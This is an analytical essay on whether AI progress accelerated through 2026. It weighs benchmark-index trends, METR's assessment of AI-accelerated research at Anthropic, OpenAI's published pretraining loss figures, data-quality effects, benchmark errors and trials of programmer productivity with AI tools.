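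Another explanation for the same pattern is that the speed-up comes partly from the scale. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, and their slopes in the fitted index are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. The formula is meant to correct for this, but the correction depends on the few models that took both old and new tests, and on the assumption that every test has the same S-shape. If the correction is too weak, a steady rise in ability would look steeper once the newer tests made up most of the index. METR's measure also joins a set of short, easy tasks to a set of longer ones, so it could have the same problem. WeirdML, which has no such join, shows no speed-up.

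GPQA is a good check on this because it is also a single, unchanging test. The best general models' odds of a right answer rose 1.6-fold in the fourteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then 3.2-fold in the next seven months, to o1. Joining different tests cannot explain that, so at least part of the speed-up is real, and Epoch AI's explanation for WeirdML looks like the better one. The mathematics index probably understates recent progress, because the April analysis used FrontierMath before its faulty questions were corrected.

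### More OOMs a year, or more ability from each

Aschenbrenner's forecast assumes that effective compute grows steadily and that each OOM brings a similar gain. If the gain per year more than doubled, either effective compute grew faster or each OOM brought a larger gain. Telling these apart requires an estimate of how many ECI points an OOM used to add, based on models that did not reason at length.

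Meta's Llama 3.1 models provide one estimate of how much scores rise with training compute. All three sizes were trained on about the same text, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their number of parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 115.4 and the 405-billion-parameter model scored 129.0, a gain of 13.6 points over 1.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute, or 8 points per OOM.

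GPT-4.5 gives another estimate of the gain per OOM. The June 2025 audit placed GPT-4.5's training compute 0.2 to 0.5 OOMs below Aschenbrenner's line, which makes it 0.5 to 0.8 OOMs above GPT-4's. Two years of better algorithms at his rate add one more OOM. GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points above GPT-4, so each OOM of effective compute added between 6 and 8 points.

At that conversion rate, 14 points a year equals 1.8 to 2.3 OOMs a year. Hardware and algorithms were expected to supply 1 of those, which leaves 0.8 to 1.3 for unhobbling, more than the audit's estimate of 0.56. From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the index rose 36 points in three and a quarter years, equal to 4.5 to 6 OOMs. Aschenbrenner's best guess was 5 OOMs from hardware and algorithms by the end of 2027. By this measure, ability is ahead of his schedule, but only because of unhobbling, for which he gave no rate.

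The estimated gain per OOM is uncertain because it comes from models that scored between 115 and 138, and it may not hold at 160. Within Llama 3.1, the gain fell from 11 points per OOM between the small and middle sizes to under 5 between the middle and largest. If that decline is real, the claim that each OOM brings a similar gain was failing for plain pretraining even before reasoning models arrived. The decline could also come from the assumed S-curve or from error ranges that are several points wide.

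By the audit's figures, growth in the supply of compute had not sped up, so the extra gain has to come from better use of the same hardware. Such gains can be large. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1, and R1, built on the same pretrained base, scored 139.7. At the rate above, the 6.6-point difference corresponds to about one order of magnitude of effective compute, but DeepSeek's RL added only a few per cent to the cost of training.

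One such switch produces a single jump, though, and doesn't explain the steeper slope that followed. The simplest explanation is that labs kept multiplying the computation they spent on RL. If RL starts at 4% of what pretraining uses, a lab can raise it 25-fold, or 1.4 OOMs, before the two are equal, while the total computation only about doubles. After that, RL can grow only as fast as the total, about half an OOM a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, makes this argument. It estimates that the length of tasks models can do is growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes a sizeable share of computing budgets. The ECI record had shown no such slowdown up to June 2026.

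### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Aschenbrenner also expected a different kind of speed-up that would begin when AI took over AI research. In November 2026, METR reported that something like it was happening at Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

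Its central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's model cards, describes AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link AECI to the public data, so AECI and ECI numbers can't be compared. To detect a speed-up, Anthropic fits two straight lines that meet at a break and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

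METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

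People disagree about whether METR's graph shows a steeper slope or a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a larger family of models, scored far above its predecessors in the spring of 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) grants that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos and the same pace before and after it, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the graph with both a jump and a change of slope, which also fits well, with the later slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. The difference matters for compute counting because counting OOMs predicts a jump from a much larger model, whereas a lasting change of slope needs another cause.

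METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. If hardware still adds half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year and the total has doubled from one OOM a year to two, then the combined contribution of algorithms and unhobbling must have tripled, from half an OOM a year to one and a half.

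Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to protect information that could help competitors. METR's team saw evidence it could not publish, including data on RL and training compute, which counts in the assessment's favour. But METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favours a non-AI factor, but the factor's name is redacted. Aschenbrenner's investor letter gives a similar figure, but it came out nineteen days after METR's assessment, so it may not be independent support.

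OpenAI's figures for its own research raise a possible objection. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools and tokens has grown about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if AI assistance had doubled the pace at Anthropic, it should have had a large effect at OpenAI too, because OpenAI's models are nearly as good. This is some evidence against a doubling, but a chip shortage could hold down the number of experiments even if researchers are choosing and analysing them better.

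The fast pace had not slowed as of December. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, reports AECI scores of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model, and 186.3 for a model that Anthropic has not released. dprkay puts the current trend at 29 points a year, so the gap between the two models is about three months of progress.

### One speed-up for each company

The blogger nostalgebraist proposed a simpler explanation in November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The pace of the best models on ECI roughly doubled in 2024 because of OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's showed no speed-up that year. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, and its models then caught up and became the frontier, as OpenAI's had before. If AI assistance had added to the gains from reasoning models, the frontier should have sped up twice, to about four times its original pace, but each company sped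 up only once. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may simply be the gain from large-scale RL, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

The public scores that Epoch AI published in September allow a rough check.

| Company | From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o, updated version (August 2024) | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 14 |
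| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023) | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 22 |

Anthropic's pace barely changed between 2023 and the autumn of 2025, even though its first reasoning model came out in February 2025, so nostalgebraist is right that the 2024 break did not happen at Anthropic. The claim that each company merely doubled its pace fits less well. After GPT-4, OpenAI's scores rose only 2 points a year, then nearly 14 points in the four months between the August version of GPT-4o and o1. Anthropic's later speed-up depends heavily on one model. It is about 1.3-fold up to Opus 4.8, but 1.7-fold if Fable 5, released twelve days later, is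 included. Each score could be off by 2 or 3 points, and those of older models by more.

This account could also explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes all developers. METR's baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, includes OpenAI's surge but ends before Anthropic's, so progress in that period already looks fast when OpenAI is in the sample.

Changing leaders also affected revenue growth. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it rose.

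The two explanations overlap, since METR also doubts that AI caused most of the change in late 2025, but they differ on 2026. Which one is right matters in practice for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that crossing the threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that automated research must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. If the speed-up came from scaling RL, Anthropic would have met only the speed requirement.

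A second break at OpenAI would be a problem for nostalgebraist's argument, because OpenAI has already had the gain from scaling RL and its researchers now rely heavily on coding agents. The scores weakly suggest one, since OpenAI's models gained 11 to 12 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and 16 to 17 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. But the 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro's score is 159 to 165, and at 159 the second rate would be below 13 points a year, hardly different from the first.

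## Pretraining loss figures published in late 2026

Test scores cannot show whether the faster gains since 2024 came from more effective compute or from more ability per OOM, because scores reflect RL, tools and test-time compute as well as pretraining. Pretraining loss reflects pretraining alone. Compute-counting forecasts depend on more compute lowering loss and on lower loss raising ability. Until late 2026, outsiders could not check either step for the leading models because the companies kept their loss figures secret.

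Du (2024) tested the second step on open models of different sizes. Across 12 sets of tasks, loss predicted the scores regardless of the size of the model or its training data. Finnveden had assumed this in 2020 without proof. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until loss fell below a threshold, which was the same for all of those tasks.

OpenAI's chief scientist published loss figures for the company's models on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He wrote that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he wanted developers to adopt loss as a shared safety measure. His argument for loss resembles the argument for compute counting. He thinks the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of text.

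### OpenAI's thirteen base models

The figures cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, each measured after pretraining and before RL. OpenAI reports log-perplexity (the loss defined earlier) on a fixed sample of its own private code. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI staff as saying they use private code because they know it isn't on the internet, so a model can't have memorised it. They also joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

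overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. The last column converts each into the probability that the model typically gives to the right next token.

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
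| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Loss fell nearly twice as much from GPT-4 to the mathematics model as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but unevenly. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, but OpenAI's next models did not build on it, and loss returned to about the same level only with GPT-5.5, fourteen months later. Steady improvement began with GPT-5.3 in early 2026.

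METR fitted two straight lines that meet at a break to these data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which leaves out OpenAI's unreleased model, estimates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The later line covers only nine months. METR has since widened the estimate to between 4 and 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

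Part of the pattern could come from how the loss was measured. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If the newer tokens held 5% more code on average, a model that predicted the code equally well would have a 5% higher loss per token, or 0.96 instead of 0.91. That could hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The change in tokens might explain some of the flat stretch but not the drop in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokens again. Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

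The sample also contains only code, so a developer that puts more code into its training mix will lower this loss figure even if the model gets no better at predicting anything else. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the share of code in the mix as one of the unglamorous choices that still bring gains.

### How much effective compute the fall implies

A scaling law can turn these slopes into growth in effective compute. In Hoffmann's formula, each OOM of well-spent compute removes about 29% of the loss above the floor, the level that even a perfect predictor could not beat. For small changes, this gives

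OOMs a year = yearly fall in loss / (0.35 × distance from the floor)

Nobody has published the loss floor for OpenAI's code. It must be below 0.68 if the range Pachocki expects to enter is reachable. The table uses several possible values for the floor and an assumed loss of about 0.9 at the break.

| Assumed floor | OOMs a year before February 2026 | OOMs a year just after | Total OOMs from GPT-4 (0.91) to the mathematics model (0.76) |
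|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Whatever the loss floor, effective compute in pretraining would have had to grow about seven times as fast after the break as before it. The multiple then rises, because each further order of magnitude of compute reduces loss by less as the model nears the floor. With steady compute growth, the yearly fall in loss should therefore have shrunk over time, but it grew much larger.

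The slow period is as hard to explain by compute counting as the fast one. Aschenbrenner's rates for hardware and algorithms give 1 OOM a year, but before 2026 none of the floors in the table gives more than a quarter of that. A fall of 0.022 would imply 1 OOM a year only if the floor were about 0.84, and the losses of OpenAI's models have already fallen below that. Even with the fast months included, the total since GPT-4 is between 0.5 and 2.5 OOMs, but his rates imply about 3.7 by December 2026.

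Other scaling laws give similar results. In the 2020 law, loss has no floor and falls 11% per OOM, which gives about 0.2 OOMs a year before the break and 1.5 after it. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, from the start-up Magic, reports the loss on held-out mathematics for four training runs, each ten times larger than the last. Loss fell from 0.890 to 0.770, 0.647 and 0.587, or about 13% per OOM on average. At that rate, OpenAI's slopes would correspond to about 0.2 OOMs a year before the break and 1.25 after it. Magic measures loss per byte of text, so changes in tokenization don't affect its figures.

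All of these laws come from other kinds of text and other companies' methods. If an OOM lowers loss on OpenAI's code by only half as much as these laws predict, every figure in the table doubles, and the totals since GPT-4 become 1 to 5 OOMs, which includes his forecast. The sevenfold ratio at the break would not change. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would replace most of this arithmetic with a measurement.

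### Delayed gains and larger runs

The simplest explanation for the break is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Many people had thought that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining in those two years. gw guesses that a second large run followed five or six months later. That timing is consistent with outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months, and OpenAI could have used chips that had accumulated in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

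A fall of 0.156 a year for nine months takes loss from 0.90 to about 0.78, which requires between 0.4 and 1.9 OOMs, depending on which floor in the table is used. At Aschenbrenner's rates, two years of hardware and algorithmic progress provide 2 OOMs. OpenAI could therefore have produced the whole drop by applying a backlog of ordinary progress, without any increase in the speed of research. GPT-4.5 also supports this account. It reached GPT-5.5's level of loss in February 2025 but was very expensive to use, and the models OpenAI sold widely over the next year used base models with higher loss.

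Additional hardware alone might have produced the drop in loss. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-5.2's base model, but its loss was close to GPT-4's, and better algorithms could have let it reach that loss with less compute than GPT-4 used. By early 2026, a run on Aschenbrenner's hardware trend line would have been about 1.5 OOMs larger than GPT-4's. Moving to a run of that size would produce the whole drop if the loss floor is about 0.6 or lower.

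One METR employee, speaking personally in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it. This is an informed opinion, but the comment gives no figures for OpenAI. The two causes are also hard to separate from outside, because a developer that solves a problem that had kept it from training larger models gains both efficiency and model size at once.

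If catching up explains most of the drop, the fall in loss should slow to roughly its long-run rate during 2027, once OpenAI has used up its idle chips and unused ideas. If the slope stayed at 0.156 a year through 2027, there would have to be another cause.

### Better data

Some of the fall could come from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much data had contributed to earlier progress, using only public methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took an open model recipe that combined that year's known improvements in design and training, and a public text dataset from the same year. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model. The early dataset had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest came from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program that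 had learned which text improves a model.

They then trained models on combinations of old and new recipes with old and new text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice, rather than by loss, because loss depends partly on how closely the test text resembles the training text. They asked how much less compute a newer combination needed for the same score.

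Better data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If they multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.65 OOMs in six years, about 0.27 OOMs a year. Data accounts for 0.18 of that and models for 0.09.

Aschenbrenner's rate of 0.5 OOMs a year would give 3 OOMs over six years, a 1,000-fold gain and about 22 times what Patel and Han found. If their result held at full scale, his best guess for algorithmic progress between GPT-4 and the end of 2027 would drop from 2 OOMs to a little over 1.

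This result may not hold at full scale, where the gain from data could be much smaller. GPT-4's training run was about two million times larger than their largest, and Patel and Han expect both numbers to change with size. Small models have little capacity, so poor text does them more harm. A very large model can learn from almost any useful text, and strict filtering leaves it with too little. They add that leading developers now train on up to 100 times as much text per parameter as they would under Hoffmann's rule, because smaller models are cheaper to run, and this makes the amount of text matter even more.

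Improvements to models probably matter more at full scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The design might save a tenth of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and three-quarters in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP would miss nearly all of the gain at 10²⁵.

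Patel and Han also argue that much of the research on model design has served to make larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into the memory and bandwidth of huge clusters. This point matters more for Aschenbrenner's compute counting, which adds hardware and algorithms as if they were separate sources of growth. If a company can't use its next tenfold increase in chips until its researchers have removed an obstacle, the gain from hardware depends partly on progress in algorithms. OpenAI's two flat years may be an example, since the company had the money and the chips but still failed to get a lower loss from them.

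The experiment also covers only published methods, and the companies' own methods may be well ahead. Magic claims that its recipe matches the loss of four leading open models on held-out mathematics with 15 to 127 times less compute, a gain of 1.2 to 2.1 OOMs. Magic is reporting on its own product, though, and only in one subject, where a recipe with more mathematics in its training text would have an advantage.

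Aschenbrenner's worry about a data wall also applies here, because developers can filter a fixed stock of web text only so many times. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which the leading companies use widely. They warn that pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data did not work, though they have no particular reason to expect that. The drop in OpenAI's loss in 2026 suggests that the data wall had not stopped pretraining progress by then, at least for predicting code.

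### AI-assisted research

AI assistance is a plausible explanation here too, since METR's work at Anthropic found that AI probably accounted for a large part of a twofold speed-up in benchmark scores. Patel and Han add a point from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, that many past improvements in training text look like work automated researchers could do by training small models on different mixtures and keeping whichever mixture scores best.

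The timing fits less well. A model released around March 2026 after a three- to four-month training run must have started training by about the end of 2025. Its developers had to settle most of the recipe before then, and programmers outside the companies only noticed coding agents becoming really useful that December. OpenAI's staff may have had better agents earlier, but according to Brockman, the research behind Spud went back two years. AI could have contributed more to models from the summer of 2026 onwards.

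Pachocki compares the recent run of AI results in mathematics to an avalanche, and says that something similar could conceivably happen to pretraining as soon as 2027. He therefore probably does not think that AI had already caused the 2026 drop.

Anthropic's loss curve is a partial check on OpenAI's, because Anthropic had no flat period to recover from. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws, published it on 4 December in reply to OpenAI, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years. The two companies' loss levels aren't directly comparable because they use different text.

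If catching up on a backlog caused most of the break at OpenAI, one would expect a milder break at Anthropic, which had no backlog. But catching up at OpenAI cannot explain any break at Anthropic, so something else, such as AI assistance, better data or one very large training run, probably added to the fall in Anthropic's loss. A faster fall there would also count against nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic's speed-up was just large-scale RL arriving a year late, because RL comes after pretraining and hardly affects pretraining loss.

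### What loss leaves out

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to RL. At the 6 to 8 ECI points per OOM estimated earlier from models without long reasoning, the 22-point gap corresponds to about 3 or 4 OOMs of effective compute. A forecaster who had seen only their pretraining losses would have expected the two models to be about equally capable.

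Over the longer period between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 Pro, the ECI record rose by 29 points while the loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed. Those 29 points are nearly the full rise expected from the essay's best guess of 5 OOMs at the lower conversion rate. Kaplan describes the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale RL greatly raised ability, as measured by ECI and other metrics, but left loss almost unchanged. He still considers loss an excellent research tool because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining.

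Loss and perplexity measure only how well a model predicts the next token of a text that somebody else wrote. Letting a model write out its reasoning therefore does not lower its perplexity, as OpenAI's post also notes. A model can become much better at choosing and checking its own tokens without predicting other people's code any better. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model knowledge, later training as letting it reach that knowledge, and the harness as letting it apply the knowledge. Aschenbrenner classed later training and the harness as unhobbling, and they accounted for most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025.

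The mathematics results at 0.76 suggest that lower loss brings new abilities, but nobody had forecast which abilities would appear at which level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, made that point when OpenAI published its graph. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of this kind, although "transformative" is too vague to test. On the table's assumptions, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about 0.5 OOMs if the floor is 0.3 and nearly 3 if it is 0.65, so the date is uncertain too.

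The 2026 break presents the opposite puzzle, because loss fell much faster but measured ability did not clearly speed up. In a note of 5 December, METR researchers report that neither ECI nor METR's own index shows a break at the same time. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Techkoll describes this as a hypothesis that METR has reviewed less closely than its reports. Better use of tokens can raise scores while loss stays flat, and OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better token use in different proportions over time. Models can write as much as they like on both indexes, so the scores reflect gains from either source.

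Noise could also mask a smaller effect. At 6 to 8 points per OOM, the faster growth in the table would add about 3 to 12 ECI points a year to a trend that was already rising by 14 points a year. Over nine months, that is 2 to 9 points, while the 90% range for a single strong model is about 6 points wide. An increase of 2 points would be nearly invisible, but one of 9 points should have shown up by now. Scoring the same models with a fixed allowance of output tokens would test METR's explanation more directly, since the gains from lower loss should then stand out.

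## Whether test scores track real ability

Loss and test scores are both stand-ins for what Aschenbrenner forecast, a model that does an AI researcher's work. Scores can rise without such a model getting much closer. A model may answer a question correctly once and fail it the next time. It may pass a test that doesn't measure much of what an employer wants, or do well on problems with known answers and still find nothing new. Models have been less useful in everyday programming than their high scores suggested. In mathematics, high scores were a poor guide to how many open problems AI would solve in the second half of 2026.

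### Easy questions, every time

Most benchmarks give a model credit for a single correct answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), published by researchers at Google, tests whether models get easy questions right every time. It has 544 questions that most people can answer, some in text and some with images. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups, each with an original and three variants that differ in wording, objects or layout.

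*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant of a question correctly on repeated attempts, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the highest score was GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. Smaller and older models can look almost as good on a lenient measure. One solved at least one question in nearly every group of variants but was consistent on only 18.6% of the groups.

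Much of the drop comes from small error rates compounding when a model has to be right several times. A model with a 97% chance on each question gets five in a row right 86% of the time, and a hundred in a row only 5% of the time. Agents can still complete programming jobs that take thousands of steps, because mistakes in code often show up when the program runs and the agent can then fix them. *Humanity's First Exam* doesn't let models use tools or revisit their answers, so it measures their uncorrected error rate. That rate matters most in jobs where a wrong answer goes straight to a customer or into a database.

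The exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. These rules excluded questions that every model always answers correctly, which must be the great majority of easy ones.

A more serious problem for compute counting is the type of question that models get wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. Other tests show a similar pattern. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed attempts at visual questions by cause. Models misread what was visible in 53% of them, failed to infer something hidden, such as a motive or an object behind an obstacle, in 41%, and used faulty logic in 5%. Longer reasoning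 does not help if it starts from a misread image, such as a wrong count of the objects in it.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) divides sight into 21 abilities and finds that they do not improve together. Models that did better overall were still bad at counting, where accuracy ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. For 61.8% of the counting questions, no model gave a correct answer. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities but was behind Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour. An index that gives each model a single score hides this unevenness. Scores on ARC's puzzles are also not evidence of good vision, because models receive the puzzles as tables of digits.

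Scores can also be wrong because some of a test's official answers are wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviews 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test from 2025, and finds that 16 of the official answers are incorrect or physically impossible. The review covered only questions that need several steps of reasoning and have one exact answer, so the error rate may differ elsewhere in the exam. If it were the same throughout, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 84%.

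Faulty questions in FrontierMath pushed scores down, leaked fixes push them up on SWE-bench, and a change of harness moved one model's ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means very little. The gains since 2023 are mostly much larger, often 50 points or more on an unchanged test, so these errors can distort the timing of the gains but can't have produced them.

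### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

OpenAI traced some of the flaws in programming benchmarks to their source material, which was bug reports and fixes that programmers had written for each other, often after long discussions. The tests that came with each fix checked that particular change, and OpenAI concluded that such tests can be too strict. They can also be too lenient, because a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, look for much more than a passing test.

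METR compared test results with maintainers' judgments in a study published in March 2026. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet of mid-2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All but 31 had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch (add it to the project) or ask for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

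Maintainers can disagree about whether to accept a patch, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that these projects had already accepted. The maintainers would merge only 68% of these. METR divided every model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points lower before the adjustment. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

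Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the reported problem or broke something else, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, acceptance hardly rose, but many patches that would once have failed the tests were now rejected only for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then mostly improved quality. Neither the test score nor the acceptance rate fully reflects this progress.

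For a forecast, the size of the gap between test scores and acceptance matters less than whether it is growing. If acceptance always runs 24 points behind the tests, scores overstate how useful models are but still show how fast they are improving. METR's study is good evidence that the gap exists but poor evidence that it is widening. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among models that held the record when they came out, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects acceptance rose faster than the scores.

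The gap also has a fairly innocent explanation, which is that each model submitted one patch without feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after the first review. METR says it is not claiming that the models were incapable of acceptable work, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the complaints. However, the human patches for these tasks changed only about 17 lines on average, and larger changes give reviewers more to object to.

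METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this on a small sample and found one exception among 27 bug reports. OpenAI's audit of the tasks that its o3 model kept failing found unfair tests in most of them. If METR's sample missed many such cases, METR has understated how many patches maintainers would accept and overstated the gap.

Its newest model was from September 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, so it is unclear whether the gap has closed. The top score is about 53% on FrontierCode and 97% on SWE-bench Verified, which suggests that it hasn't, but the two benchmarks use different tasks, so this comparison doesn't measure the same gap.

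### Whether AI makes programmers faster

METR had already tested usefulness more directly, with a randomised trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools. When allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

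Developers in METR's 2025 randomized trial expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval roughly 2% to 39%). At the time, the best models could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by themselves, so a forecaster relying on those scores would have expected a considerable speed-up.

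The result covers a narrow group of programmers. They knew their projects extremely well, so a model could add little to their knowledge, and the projects had high standards. A beginner, or an expert in an unfamiliar project, might have saved time with the same tools. Still, the gap between the programmers' impressions and the recorded times is a reason for caution about any survey in which people estimate their own gains from AI.

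METR ran the experiment again from August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. For the original participants who returned, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI, and others left out the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. Both would hide gains, so METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger. The change from an estimated slowdown to an estimated speed-up among the returning programmers, in under a year, fits the rise in scores over that period, but the trial is too noisy to show whether the two moved at the same rate.

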